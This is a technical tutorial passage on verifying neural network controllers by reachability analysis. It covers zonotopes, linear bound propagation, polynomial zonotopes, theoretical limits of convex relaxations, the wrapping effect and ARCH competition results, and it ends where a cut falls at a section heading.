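Applying a matrix W to a zonotope with generators g_i gives a zonotope with the same weights and new generators W g_i. For instance, the map (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂) turns the unit square into a diamond of area 2. A zonotope represents this diamond exactly, while the smallest axis-aligned box around it has area 4.

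A ReLU can bend the set, so it may need an approximation. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) distinguishes three cases by the range [l, u] of the neuron's input z, where u is the upper end of the range, not the command. If u ≤ 0, the output is zero. If l ≥ 0, the output equals the input. Both cases are affine, so the method can handle them exactly. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, and the method has to enclose the bend between two parallel lines.

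The upper line is the chord from (l, 0) to (u, u). Its slope is λ = u/(u − l) and its equation is λz − λl. The lower line is its parallel through the origin, λz. It never rises above the ReLU, since z ≥ λz for positive z and 0 ≥ λz for negative z. Therefore

λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ λz − λl.

The line halfway between them is λz − λl/2, and the ReLU is never further than −λl/2 from it (a positive number, because l is negative). The zonotope rule follows directly:

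ReLU(z) = λz − λl/2 + (−λl/2) · e_new, with e_new in [−1, 1].

The offset and the error radius are equal. Since z is a weighted sum of the existing generators, the rule scales them by λ, shifts the centre and adds one generator for the error.

The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) derives the formula from the other direction, starting with the flat box [0, u] that intervals give and shearing it into a parallelogram of slope s and height u(1 − s). Increasing s tightens the parallelogram, but beyond s = u/(u − l) it no longer covers the ReLU at z = l. The book also notes that the parallelogram includes negative outputs, which a ReLU never produces and the interval box excludes. At a single neuron, then, neither enclosure contains the other, and tools often use both. *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (2022) combines them by intersecting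 the zonotope with a known box before applying the ReLU. If the box cuts anything off, the neuron's input range shrinks, and so does the ReLU enclosure.

### The running example with zonotopes

The initial set [−1, 1] is x = e₁. Both neurons have l = −1 and u = 1, so λ = 0.5 and the error radius is 0.25:

ReLU(x) = 0.5e₁ + 0.25 + 0.25e₂
ReLU(−x) = −0.5e₁ + 0.25 + 0.25e₃

The command is the second line minus the first, which is −e₁ − 0.25e₂ + 0.25e₃. In other words, it is −x with an error of at most 0.5. Adding the plant's 1.2e₁ gives

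x(k+1) = 0.2e₁ − 0.25e₂ + 0.25e₃,

so the next state lies in [−0.7, 0.7]. The exact set is [−0.2, 0.2]. Since [−0.7, 0.7] lies inside the initial set, this one step already proves that |x| stays at most 1, for 10 steps or any other number.

The zonotope's bound on the command is looser than the interval bound, [−1.5, 1.5] against [−1, 1]. But its bound on the next state is three times tighter, because the −e₁ in the command cancels most of the plant's 1.2e₁. Someone who compared the two methods only on the network's output range would therefore choose the wrong one.

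The remaining looseness comes from treating two equal errors as independent. Since ReLU(x) = 0.5x + 0.5|x|, the true value of e₂ is 2|x| − 1, and the same calculation for the other neuron gives the same value for e₃. The errors would therefore cancel, but the zonotope rule gives each neuron its own weight, so the computation has to allow for e₂ = −1 and e₃ = 1 at once.

The defective controller from the discussion of testing, with its extra term 8000 · ReLU(x − 0.9998), had a 79% chance of passing 4,603 random runs, but it cannot pass here. The extra neuron is unstable, and the factor 8000 scales both its slope of 0.0001 and its error radius to 0.8. The next state becomes x ± 1.3, which gives [−2.3, 2.3], so the verdict is "unknown". The enclosure does not show where the defect is or prove that one exists, but no sound method could have returned a set inside [−1, 1], since the true set reaches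 1.8.

### The number of generators

Every unstable neuron adds a generator, and each later layer multiplies all the generators by its weights. After k layers of n neurons there may be kn new generators, and L layers take roughly L²n³/2 multiplications in total. If all 100 neurons in the cruise control network are unstable and the computation starts with four generators (a position and a speed for each car), one pass takes about 90,600 multiplications. That is 26 times as many as with intervals, but a laptop can still do them easily. For five layers of 1,000 neurons, the ratio exceeds a thousand.

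The generators also accumulate from one control step to the next. Fifty steps of cruise control could add 5,000 generators to a plant with six state variables. Tools therefore apply order reduction (the order of a zonotope is its number of generators per dimension). They replace the generators that contribute least with the smallest box that contains their combined effect. For example, (0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.05) become (0.2, 0) and (0, 0.15). The result is still an enclosure, but the merged generators lose their links to everything else.

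The bound depends heavily on when a tool does this reduction. If it reduces the command in the running example before passing it to the plant, −e₁ − 0.25e₂ + 0.25e₃ becomes 1.5e₄. The next state is then 1.2e₁ + 1.5e₄, or [−2.7, 2.7], which is wider than the interval bound. If it reduces after the plant has acted, the three generators merge into 0.7e₄ and the set does not change.

Careful order reduction can have little effect on what a method can certify. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, tested it on classifiers with 200 neurons per layer, where each layer adds about 200 generators. When they limited these generators to 128, the share of the input plane on which their method could certify the classifier's answer fell by at most 1.3 percentage points.

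### Linear bounds

Zonotopes bound each ReLU between two parallel lines. Linear bound propagation doesn't require the lines to be parallel. The upper line is still the chord, but the lower line can be αz for any slope α between 0 and 1. The best-known version is CROWN, which *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) describes as mathematically identical to DeepPoly.

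The computation runs backwards, from the quantity of interest to the input. To bound the next state in the running example from above, start with

x(k+1) = 1.2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The upper bound uses the lower line αx for ReLU(x), which has a negative coefficient, and the upper line (1 − x)/2 for ReLU(−x), which has a positive one. Substituting both gives (0.7 − α)x + 0.5, which is at most 0.5 + |0.7 − α| on [−1, 1]. The lower bound is computed the same way, with the upper and lower lines swapped. In a deeper network, the tool repeats the substitution layer by layer until the bound depends only on the input.

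The result depends on α. A slope of 0 gives [−1.2, 1.2], a slope of 1 gives [−0.8, 0.8], and a slope of 0.7 gives [−0.5, 0.5], which is tighter than the zonotope bound. The best slope depends on the plant's coefficient, 1.2. If the tool bounds the command alone, the same substitution gives an upper bound of 1 + α, so the best slope is 0, which is the worst choice for the closed loop. This is a good reason to treat the network and the plant as a single function, as Li and colleagues do in their tutorial on α,β-CROWN. The α in that name refers to slopes that the tool tunes by gradient ascent.

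According to Li and colleagues, one backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient. But the lines for each ReLU depend on the range of its input, so the tool first has to bound every hidden neuron. Running a separate backward pass for each neuron gives the tightest ranges, but brings the total computation to order L²n³, the same as for zonotopes. Using intervals to find the ranges takes less computation but makes the lines looser.

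Two tighter methods keep more constraints. The triangle relaxation uses the chord and both lower lines, 0 and z, which bound the smallest convex region around a single ReLU. Computing a bound then requires solving a linear program. In the running example it gives [−0.5, 0.5], the same as the best-tuned slope. Multi-neuron relaxations enclose several ReLUs at once. The identity ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x holds for every x, so it also holds everywhere in the smallest convex set that jointly encloses the two neurons. The command is then exactly −x, and the next state's range is exactly [−0.2, 0.2].

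Competition results give some evidence about which approach works better in practice, but they do not isolate the effect of the enclosure. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranks α,β-CROWN first among seven tools, with PyRAT and CORA, which rely on zonotopes, third and fourth. All three split the problem into smaller pieces when the first bounds fail, so the ranking also reflects their splitting strategies and use of graphics processors. CORA entered only 9 of the 25 benchmarks and scored nothing on the others.

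### Polynomial zonotopes

In a polynomial zonotope, the weights can appear in powers and products, such as α₁² or α₁α₂, as well as alone. The set can therefore be curved, and it can represent nonlinear as well as linear dependence between two quantities.

The running example needs only a square. On [−1, 1], |x| differs from x² + 1/8 by at most 1/8. Writing ReLU(x) as (x + |x|)/2 then gives

For −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, ReLU(x) ≈ x/2 + x²/2 + 1/16 and ReLU(−x) ≈ −x/2 + x²/2 + 1/16, each with an error of at most 1/16.

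The x² terms in the command cancel because both refer to the same x. This leaves −x with an error of at most 1/8, so the next state lies in [−0.325, 0.325].

| Method | Next state lies in | Work for L layers of n neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | [−2.2, 2.2] | proportional to Ln² |
| Linear bounds, slope 0 | [−1.2, 1.2] | up to L²n³ |
| Linear bounds, slope 1 | [−0.8, 0.8] | up to L²n³ |
| Zonotope | [−0.7, 0.7] | up to L²n³ |
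| Linear bounds, tuned slope 0.7 | [−0.5, 0.5] | up to L²n³ per tuning round |
| Triangle relaxation | [−0.5, 0.5] | a linear program for each bound |
| Polynomial zonotope, degree 2 | [−0.325, 0.325] | depends on the number of terms |
| Both neurons jointly | [−0.2, 0.2] | rises steeply with the number of neurons taken together |

Sums and products of polynomial zonotopes are again polynomial zonotopes, so order reduction is the only approximation needed for a plant with polynomial equations. The main drawback is the number of terms. With 4 weights there are 70 possible terms of degree 4 or less, but with 104 weights, one for each neuron in the cruise control network and four for the cars, there are 5.4 million. In practice, tools allow products only among a few weights that describe the initial set, and represent the neurons' errors with ordinary generators.

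Networks with tanh or sigmoid activations need a polynomial approximation at every neuron and a bound on its error over the neuron's whole input range. Nearly all reachability tools use Taylor polynomials, which fit the function best at the centre of the range. Xie and Alanwar replace them with Chebyshev polynomials, which spread the error across the range, and leave the rest of the method unchanged.

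Their argument for doing so comes from complex analysis. The sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is smooth on the real line but goes to infinity at the complex points ±πi. A Taylor series converges only within the distance from its centre to the nearest such point, called a singularity. For a series centred at zero, adding terms makes the approximation worse when a neuron's input is more than π from zero. Xie and Alanwar prove that as the degree N grows, the largest half-width a Taylor bound can certify to within a tolerance tol approaches d · tol^(1/N), where d is the distance to the nearest singularity, so it does not exceed d. Chebyshev polynomials have no such limit, and the degree they need grows roughly in proportion to the half-width. On [−4, 4], the maximum error at degree 4 is 0.82 for the Taylor polynomial and 0.031 for the Chebyshev polynomial. At degree 32, the errors are 700 and 0.00000000006.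 Steep sigmoids, which controllers use to switch smoothly between modes, have singularities closer to the real line, so Taylor bounds for them are limited to smaller half-widths.

The gain is much smaller in whole networks. On single random tanh layers, the Taylor enclosure was 1.02 times as wide as the Chebyshev one when the neurons' inputs had a half-width of 0.5, and 45.7 times as wide at a half-width of 6. Over two to four layers, the ratio settled at about 1.3, and the Chebyshev enclosures were 1.4 to 1.6 times as wide as the true range. In closed loops with sigmoid or tanh networks, the Chebyshev version could start from initial sets 1.05 to 1.67 times as wide. The two versions agreed to eight digits on the competition benchmarks Xie and Alanwar tried with their published initial sets. The Chebyshev version has no advantage for ReLU networks, since a ReLU has a corner and no blow-up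 points. It tied with the Taylor version in closed loop and was 11 to 15% worse on single layers.

Using Chebyshev instead of Taylor polynomials adds almost no computing time, since computing the coefficients takes on the order of N² operations for both. Xie and Alanwar also ran the Taylor version on smaller and smaller pieces of the initial set until it covered what the Chebyshev version certified, which took 1.4 to 3 times as many runs.

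They also report that their first experiments overstated the advantage because the Taylor version, their baseline, used error bounds 9 to 30 times larger than the true error on sigmoids. When they tightened these bounds, the advantage in closed loop fell from 1.33–1.38 to 1.09–1.22. Few papers on enclosures take this much care with their baseline, so a large reported advantage over an older method may partly reflect a weak implementation of that method.

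### What these enclosures cannot prove

Several theorems limit what intervals and convex relaxations can prove. They are easy to misread because most are about whether some suitable network exists, while a certifier has to analyze one particular network.

The main theorem of Mirman and colleagues concerns networks that must classify the points −2, 0 and 2 on a line as negative, positive and negative. It states that no ReLU network, whatever its shape, allows interval bounds to prove the right sign on every interval of radius below 1 around each point. If a network f did, it would be positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so f(−1) = f(1) = 0 by continuity. But whenever a ReLU network has the same value at two points, the interval bounds on some interval strictly between them include that value. Here the value is 0, so the bounds cannot prove that f is positive on that interval.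 A network with one hidden layer can still have the right sign on all these intervals, but interval bounds cannot prove it on all of them.

The theorem depends on the radii going all the way up to 1. In 2020, Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved that for any continuous function on a closed, bounded domain and any ε > 0, some ReLU network has interval bounds within ε of the function's true range on every box. A provable network therefore exists if the radii stop at 0.99. Mirman and colleagues offer their theorem as an explanation of why certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, had stalled near 60% while ordinary accuracy exceeded 95%. That seems too strong, because image benchmarks use small fixed radii, not radii that reach the decision boundary. Their result for networks with one hidden layer doesn't need radii that reach the boundary. For any radius α up to 1, no such network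 has interval bounds that prove the correct signs around ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points (nine when α = 0.5) with alternating labels, spaced 2 apart.

For control, the existence of a network with tight interval bounds is little help, because physics fixes the plant. In the running example, the interval bounds on the network's command are exact for every interval of x, but the bound on the next state is still eleven times too wide.

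Baader and colleagues extended the question to tighter relaxations. They call an analysis precise if its bounds equal the function's true range on every box. Among piecewise linear functions of one input, intervals can be precise for monotone functions, given a suitable network, but not for |x|. Linear bounds and the triangle relaxation also handle all convex functions, and multi-neuron relaxations handle every piecewise linear function. With two inputs, even the triangle relaxation fails on max(x, y). If a network computes it as y + ReLU(x − y) on the unit square, the triangle's chord gives an upper bound of (x + y + 1)/2, which is 1.5 at (1, 1), while the true maximum is 1. Baader and colleagues prove that every finite ReLU network for max(x, y) has such an error on some box. The error can still be made arbitrarily small, because the theorem from 2020 also covers every relaxation tighter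 than intervals.

Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, prove that multi-neuron relaxations do not escape these limits. They consider the tightest relaxation that works one layer at a time, which encloses all the neurons of a layer in the smallest convex set. In their example, the first layer maps a square to a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two spikes along the axes to (2, 0) and (0, 2). The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is at least 1 on this shape. Any convex set that contains both spikes also contains the midpoint between their tips, (1, 1), where the expression is 0, so the relaxation's lower bound is at most 0. For any number T, they construct a network on which the bound is off by at least T. The relaxation remains incomplete if it treats any fixed number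 of layers together, and the incompleteness also affects sigmoid and tanh networks.

Unlike the existence theorems, this one applies directly to certification, because a certifier may be given such a network. Mao and colleagues also prove that two methods avoid the problem. The first adds ReLU neurons that leave the network's function unchanged but make the layer-by-layer bounds exact, and a polynomial number of them is enough. The second splits the input set into convex pieces and bounds each separately, as the leading verifiers already do.

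## Carrying the bounds through the closed loop over time

The bounds so far cover a single control step, but the cruise control claim covers 50 steps and the cart-pole claim covers 500. To cover every step, a tool repeats the one-step computation, starting each time from the enclosure that the previous step produced. Any excess width in that enclosure therefore carries into the next step as if the loop could reach those extra states.

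The network in the running example has no constant terms, so halving the width of a set halves the width of its bounds. Each method therefore multiplies the bound on |x| by a fixed factor at every step.

| Method | Factor per step | Bound after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Zonotope, with the command boxed before it reaches the plant | 2.7 | 20,589 |
| Intervals | 2.2 | 2,656 |
| Linear bounds, slope 0 | 1.2 | 6.2 |
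| Zonotope | 0.7 | 0.028 |
| Linear bounds, tuned slope 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Polynomial zonotope, degree 2 | 0.325 | 0.00001 |
| True reachable set | 0.2 | 0.0000001 |

After ten steps the zonotope bound is about 275,000 times too wide, but it still proves that |x| stays at most 1 because it shrinks at every step. The interval bound exceeds 1 at the first step and stays above it. Over a long horizon, having a per-step growth factor below 1 matters far more than having one close to the true value.

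### One control period

For a plant that moves continuously, a tool goes through four steps in every control period:

1. It pushes the enclosure of the current state through the network, which gives an enclosure of the command.
2. It holds the command by treating it as an extra state variable whose rate of change is zero until the next control instant.
3. It encloses the plant's motion at every moment of the period, not only at the end, and compares the result with the unsafe set.
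4. It simplifies the set at the end of the period and starts again from there.

The third step is the new one. The plant in the running example jumps from step to step, but a continuous plant can behave in exactly the same way at the control instants. With a control period of 1 s, it is

rate of change of x = a(x + 5u), where a = ln 1.2 ≈ 0.1823.

While u stays fixed, x + 5u grows by 20% per second, so after one second x becomes 1.2(x + 5u) − 5u = 1.2x + u, as before.

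This plant has an exact solution, but most plants don't. Unlike an ordinary simulation, validated integration computes an approximation together with a proven bound on its error, and it does so for a whole set of starts at once. The usual tool for this is the Taylor model, a polynomial plus an error interval. The polynomial depends on the starting state x₀, the command u and the time t. For the plant above, with terms up to t², it is

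x(t) = x₀ + (at + a²t²/2)(x₀ + 5u) + error, with the error in [−ε, ε].

The tool finds ε by guessing and checking. In the true motion, x(t) equals x₀ plus the integral of a(x + 5u) from time 0 to t. The tool inserts the polynomial and the guessed error interval into the right-hand side and gets back the same polynomial plus two extra terms, (a³t³/6)(x₀ + 5u) and a term of size at most aε. Since x₀ and u both lie in [−1, 1], x₀ + 5u is at most 6 in size, so over one second the extra terms total at most 0.0061 + 0.1823ε. If this bound is no larger than ε, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that the true motion stays within the guessed interval. A guess of 0.007 fails because the bound is 0.0073, but a guess of 0.0075 succeeds because the bound is 0.0074. If no reasonable guess succeeds, the tool shortens the time step or uses a polynomial of higher degree.

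At the end of the period the model gives 1.199x₀ + 0.995u ± 0.0075, close to the exact 1.2x₀ + u. Replacing u with the zonotope's command, −x₀ with an error of at most 0.5, gives a next state in [−0.709, 0.709], compared with [−0.7, 0.7] from the exact formula. Nearly all of the looseness in this example therefore comes from the network. Adding the t³ term would cut ε to about 0.0003.

When a nonlinear plant's equations contain products or sines, each integration produces terms of higher degree. The tool keeps the terms up to a chosen degree, bounds the rest over the ranges of the variables, and adds that bound to the error interval. JuliaReach, one of the tools in the ARCH competition, has separate settings for the degree in time and the degree in the starting state. For every benchmark whose settings Sasaki and colleagues report, it used degree 1 in the starting state and 3 or 5 in time.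 With these settings, its polynomials can follow a curved path closely but describe the shape of the set only to first order.

When the tool checks the times between control instants, a constant error interval can make the bound too loose to prove safety. In the running example, the initial set touches the limit of 1. An error interval of ±0.0075 over the whole period raises the bound to 1.0075 at time 0, so the tool must return "unknown" even though no run exceeds 1. Inserting the model into the integral once more fixes this, because the error then starts at zero and grows more slowly than the polynomial part shrinks.

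Proving that a system reaches its goal can be just as delicate. In the simple car benchmark, simulated runs enter the goal box only at the final time, 10 s. JuliaReach gets a smaller set by evaluating its Taylor model at exactly t = 10 instead of over the last short time interval.

### Why the command must stay tied to the state

As shown for the one-step bounds, a zonotope analysis can account for the controller's command cancelling part of the plant's motion only if the tool passes the command on as an expression in the state. If the tool passes on only the command's range, the width of the state bounds is multiplied by 2.7 at each step instead of 0.7.

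Dropping the link between state and command is equivalent to replacing the controller with an adversary that can choose any command in the range at any state. At x = 1 the real controller applies −1, which pushes the state back, but an adversary limited to the exact range [−1, 1] can apply +1 and reach 2.2. The adversary's exact reachable set is therefore [−2.2, 2.2], and tightening the bounds on the network alone cannot shrink it.

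Ignoring the link between state and control input does the most damage when the plant is unstable without control, because the proof then depends entirely on the controller pushing in the right direction for each state. If the plant were x(k+1) = 0.3x(k) + 0.2u(k), the adversary could push the state no further than 0.5, and even a tool that ignored the link could prove the claim.

### The wrapping effect

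In one dimension, every enclosure is an interval. With two or more state variables, the set also has a shape, and enclosing it in a simpler shape at each step makes the enclosure grow, a problem called the wrapping effect.

If a plant only rotates the plane by 45 degrees per step and starts from the square with corners (±1, ±1), then after one step the corners lie on the axes, at distance √2 from the centre. The smallest axis-aligned box around the rotated square has a half-width of √2. If the tool continues from this box and boxes the result again at each step, the width grows by a factor of √2 every time. After 10 steps the box is 32 times as wide as the original square and has 1,024 times its area, while the true set is the original square again. A zonotope introduces no error here, since the tool only has to rotate its two generators.

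Shorter steps make the problem worse, even though they improve accuracy in simulation. Covering the same total angle in 100 steps of 4.5 degrees, with a new box at each step, multiplies the width by about 1,430 instead of 32. As the steps approach zero length, each full turn multiplies the width by a factor that approaches e^(2π), or about 535.

The TORA benchmark, the cart with a rotating weight from the first section, is close to a pure rotation. The cart's position x₁ and speed x₂ follow

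rate of change of x₁ = x₂, rate of change of x₂ = −x₁ + 0.1 sin(x₃),

where x₃ is the angle of the weight. Without the small last term, the pair (x₁, x₂) turns by one radian per second, or a little over three full turns in the 20 s of the claim. Boxing the set once per control period of 1 s would multiply its width by 1.38 each time, and by about 640 over 20 periods. The initial set has a half-width of 0.05 in both variables, so the box would reach a half-width of about 32, while the claim allows values up to 2. A tool that used boxes between periods would have to split the initial set very finely to verify TORA.

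Zonotopes avoid wrapping only while the map is linear and the tool keeps all the generators. Order reduction encloses some of the generators in a box, and the errors from nonlinear terms also enter as boxes, so wrapping then affects these parts of the set.

### Three layers and eight layers

A deeper network adds more error per step, which can push the growth factor above 1. Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, measured this on a model of two tanks with a constant inflow, where the first tank drains into the second. They trained networks to predict both fill levels 4 s ahead, then applied each network to its own output for up to 40 steps. The network replaces the plant and there is no controller, but carrying the bounds from step to step raises the same difficulty as in a control loop.

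They trained three ordinary networks at each depth, three and eight layers, and ran each network from 20 initial sets, for 60 runs per depth. They passed the zonotope from each step to the next without enclosing it in a box, and reduced it to 20 generators per dimension after every step. For comparison, they simulated 2,000 random starts from each initial set.

With three layers, every enclosure stayed finite. The ratio of enclosure size to sampled-set size rose from 1.3 to 4.3 within 33 steps, with a maximum of 6.9. With eight layers, the median enclosure size passed a million after 11 steps and reached 2.9 · 10³⁷ after 30, while the sampled sets shrank by a factor of more than 10,000. The computation failed in 26 of the 60 runs because the numbers became too large.

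Of the 60 runs at eight layers, 41 exceeded a size of 1,000 and the other 19 stayed below 10, a split that the median doesn't show. A threshold in the set's initial width would explain this. In the running example the growth factor is the same at every width, but in most networks a wider set makes more neurons unstable or covers more of their curvature, so the factor grows with the set. A set that starts below the threshold then shrinks, while one that starts slightly above it grows faster and faster. If this explanation is right, splitting the initial set can help far more than one would expect from the width of the first enclosure.

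Fingerhut and colleagues tested whether order reduction was causing the enclosure to grow. Keeping 200 generators per dimension instead of 20 made the enclosure about ten times smaller after 20 steps. But the median step at which it became 100 times larger than the sampled set did not change for either the tanks or a pendulum.

Their own networks are built to avoid the divergence. Each one is the difference of two subnetworks that have only non-negative weights, so the output of each subnetwork never falls when an input rises. Each subnetwork therefore reaches its minimum and maximum over a box at opposite corners, and evaluating both subnetworks at those corners gives bounds on the network's output. These enclosures stayed close to the sampled sets, even though the method encloses the set in a box at every step.

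Boxing loosens the bounds so little here because more water in either tank now never means less water in either tank later. For such a system, the lowest and highest corners of the smallest box around the reachable set are reachable, so drawing a new box at each step doesn't loosen the bounds. A rotating system like TORA lacks this property. Fingerhut and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence over several steps covers only a system of this favourable kind. The comparison also changes both the network and the bounding method, and they trained their own networks to have small enclosures.

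### The ARCH competition

The ARCH competition tests how well complete tools carry bounds through the closed loop over time. In 2026, its neural controller category had 12 benchmarks and four tools. The developers submitted their tools as Docker images, packages that run the same way on any machine, and the organisers ran them all on one server with a 64-core processor and 995 GB of memory.

Sasaki and colleagues state that the aim is to present the range of existing solutions, not to rank the tools. The results are a poor basis for a ranking because the participants agreed on the benchmarks by compromise, which may favour some tools, the tools use programming languages of different speeds, and the developers tune their tools to each benchmark. In *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report*, Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2024) proposed a future comparison on unseen benchmarks without tuning,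 but in 2026 CORA's developers still adjusted its parameters for every benchmark. Because the reported running times come from tuned tools, someone with a new controller should not expect to match them at the first attempt.

The tools differ most in how they represent sets and how they connect the network to the plant:

- CORA, written in MATLAB, uses polynomial zonotopes for the network and has its own reachability algorithms for the plant. It can refine its approximation of individual neurons automatically.
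- CROWN-Reach extends the verifier α,β-CROWN. It bounds the command between linear functions of the state and inserts them symbolically into the Taylor models for the plant, which preserves the link between state and command. It can also split the initial set and process the parts in parallel.
- immrax builds a larger system whose variables describe the enclosure, such as the lower and upper bound of each state variable. A single run of this larger system gives the enclosure over time. It assumes continuous feedback instead of sample-and-hold.
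- JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the plant, so it has to convert the set from one form to the other in every control period.

The following table gives the verdicts and times in seconds for four of the benchmarks. A dash means that the report lists no result.

| Benchmark | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 50 | verified, 3.2 | verified, 2.9 | verified, 0.12 | verified, 0.49 |
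| TORA, ReLU controller, stay in the box | 20 | verified, 9.0 | verified, 2.9 | – | verified, 65.6 |
| TORA, ReLU/tanh controller, reach the goal | 10 | verified, 2.4 | verified, 5.9 | verified, 0.04 | verified, 0.12 |
| TORA, sigmoid controller, reach the goal | 10 | verified, 4.7 | verified, 7.1 | verified, 0.04 | verified, 0.15 |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 | unknown, 95.0 | – | – | unknown, 7.5 |
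| CartPole | 500 | verified on a smaller initial set, 227.2 | unknown, 6.5 | – | – |

CROWN-Reach's CartPole result appears under the name "Balancing", but the 2024 report lists the same verdict, with almost the same time, as CartPole.

Cruise control is easy for all four tools, but they differ more on TORA with the ReLU controller. JuliaReach could not keep the error small enough over the whole initial set, so it split the set into 240 boxes and analysed them one after another. CROWN-Reach needed only 12 parts. JuliaReach verified the two smaller TORA controllers, which have 20 neurons per hidden layer and run for half as many control steps, in a fraction of a second without splitting.

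### Why docking is still unsolved

In the docking benchmark, a spacecraft approaches another one and must respect a speed limit that falls as it gets closer:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 2n · distance, with n = 0.001027, for 40 s.

Both speed and distance are square roots of sums of squares. Sasaki and colleagues blame this safety condition, the only nonlinear one in the competition. The other conditions compare single variables, or simple sums of them, with a limit, and a zonotope gives the range of such a sum directly. For speed and distance, the tool has to bound a nonlinear function over the whole enclosure, which adds further error.

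But this can hardly be the whole explanation, because CORA's reachable set "explodes over time" on this benchmark while the simulated runs look stable, and the shape of the unsafe set doesn't affect that growth. The plant is linear and turns by only a few degrees in 40 s, so wrapping in the plant is probably not the cause either. The network has 512 tanh neurons, and CORA has to bound them over positions that differ by up to 36 in each direction. Errors in bounding the network's command therefore seem the most likely source of the growth.

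The claim also leaves little room for error. In the least favourable start, the spacecraft is at (70, 70) and moves at 0.28 in each direction. Its speed is 0.396 and the limit there is 0.403, a margin of under 2%. An enclosure that overstates the speed by 0.008 near this start fails.

JuliaReach did verify the claim when its developers halved the range of initial velocities. The highest initial speed is then 0.198, which is below the constant 0.2 even before the distance term is added, and the smallest initial margin is about 28 times as large as for the full range. This success therefore gives little reason to think that JuliaReach could verify the full claim. The table's time of 7.5 s also appears to be for this smaller problem, since the report gives 7 s for it.

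### Why CartPole is hard

CartPole's control period is 0.02 s, so the 10 s horizon contains 500 control steps. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that this high frequency makes the enclosures more conservative and prevents most tools from solving the benchmark.

The claim is also hard to prove because the goal region is so much smaller than the initial set. The cart's position and the pole's angle start anywhere in [−0.1, 0.1] and must lie within 0.001 of zero from second 8 onwards. The enclosure therefore has to become 100 times narrower in 400 steps, shrinking by at least 1.15% per step on average. The true set may shrink faster than that, but the error a tool adds can't exceed the difference. A safety claim with generous limits, by contrast, could be proved even if the enclosure grew slightly for a while.

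Of the four tools, only CORA verified CartPole, but only on an initial set with 40% of the original width in each of the four dimensions, or 2.6% of the original volume. If CORA could verify the rest of the original set equally well, about 40 runs would cover it, but parts further from the centre may be harder.

GoTube, a statistical tool that took part in 2024, verified the CartPole claim on the full initial set in 40 s at 90% confidence. It constructs a tube that encloses the runs with a chosen confidence. At every time step it works from the initial set rather than from its previous enclosure, so errors do not accumulate and no wrapping occurs. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues call its results impressive but warn that comparing them with those of the sound tools may be unfair, since "verified" means something weaker here. Still, the result suggests that the controller is probably fine and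 that the difficulty lies in carrying enclosures through 500 steps.

### Size limits and progress since 2019

The controllers in the competition are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. They have at most 12 inputs and 6 outputs, both in the airplane benchmark. Tools can analyse much larger networks in isolation, but in a closed loop they must repeat the analysis at every control step. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that this repeated interaction is what limits the tools.

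The type of controller can also limit reachability analysis. The aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark uses nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory, such as "do not climb", and the highest output of the active network selects the next advisory. Two states in the same enclosure may lead to different advisories, after which different networks control them. CROWN-Reach checks at each step that the whole set leads to a single advisory. CORA and JuliaReach do not support this kind of switching, and their developers wrote special programs for the benchmark.

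The field advanced quickly in its first years. In 2019 there were five benchmarks and three tools, and according to Manzanas Lopez and colleagues each tool verified fewer than two benchmarks on average. *ARCH-COMP20 Category Report* (Johnson, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2020) describes seven benchmarks and four tools. The developers ran the tools on their own machines, so the times were hard to compare. The competition began using the shared server in 2023. By 2024 there were five tools and the 12 benchmarks still in use.

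Since then progress has been slower. The *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) reused the 2024 benchmarks, and CORA's main gain was verifying a navigation controller that it could not verify the year before. In 2026 the verdicts were essentially the same again, and the main change was JuliaReach's speed. Its time for the ReLU version of TORA fell from 232 s to 66 s after its developers rewrote the Taylor-model libraries. Part of that gain reversed a slowdown caused by changes in the Julia compiler, as the same benchmark had taken 184 s in 2024.

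The stated size limits have not changed since 2024 either. Because the benchmarks are the same each year, the results show whether tools get faster on small controllers but give little evidence of how the methods would perform on larger ones.

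## Exact reachability and what it costs

Much of the excess width in the enclosures so far comes from unstable neurons, where the tool replaces the bent graph of the ReLU with a convex region that contains it. Exact methods instead analyse the graph's two straight pieces separately.

Fixing each neuron as on (its output equals its input) or off (its output is zero) makes the network's command an affine function of the state, u = Cx + d. The states that produce a given on/off pattern satisfy one linear inequality per neuron, so within a flat-sided initial set they form a polytope, a bounded convex region with flat sides. If the plant is also affine, with next state Ax + Bu, the loop sends every state x in that polytope to (A + BC)x + Bd. The image is another polytope, which a program can compute without adding any extra states. The reachable set after one step is the union of these images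 over all patterns.

The running example has two pieces. On [0, 1] the first neuron is on and the second is off, so the next state is 0.2x and the image is [0, 0.2]. On [−1, 0] the first neuron is off and the second is on, and the image is [−0.2, 0]. The union of the two images, [−0.2, 0.2], is the exact set of next states.

The defective controller, with its extra term 8000 · ReLU(x − 0.9998), has a third piece, [0.9998, 1], on which the next state is 8000.2x − 7998.4 and runs from about 0.2 to 1.8. The zonotope could only return "unknown" for this controller, but an exact method returns "falsified". By solving 8000.2x − 7998.4 > 1, it also finds that starts above 0.9999 violate the claim on the first step.

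### Splitting with star sets

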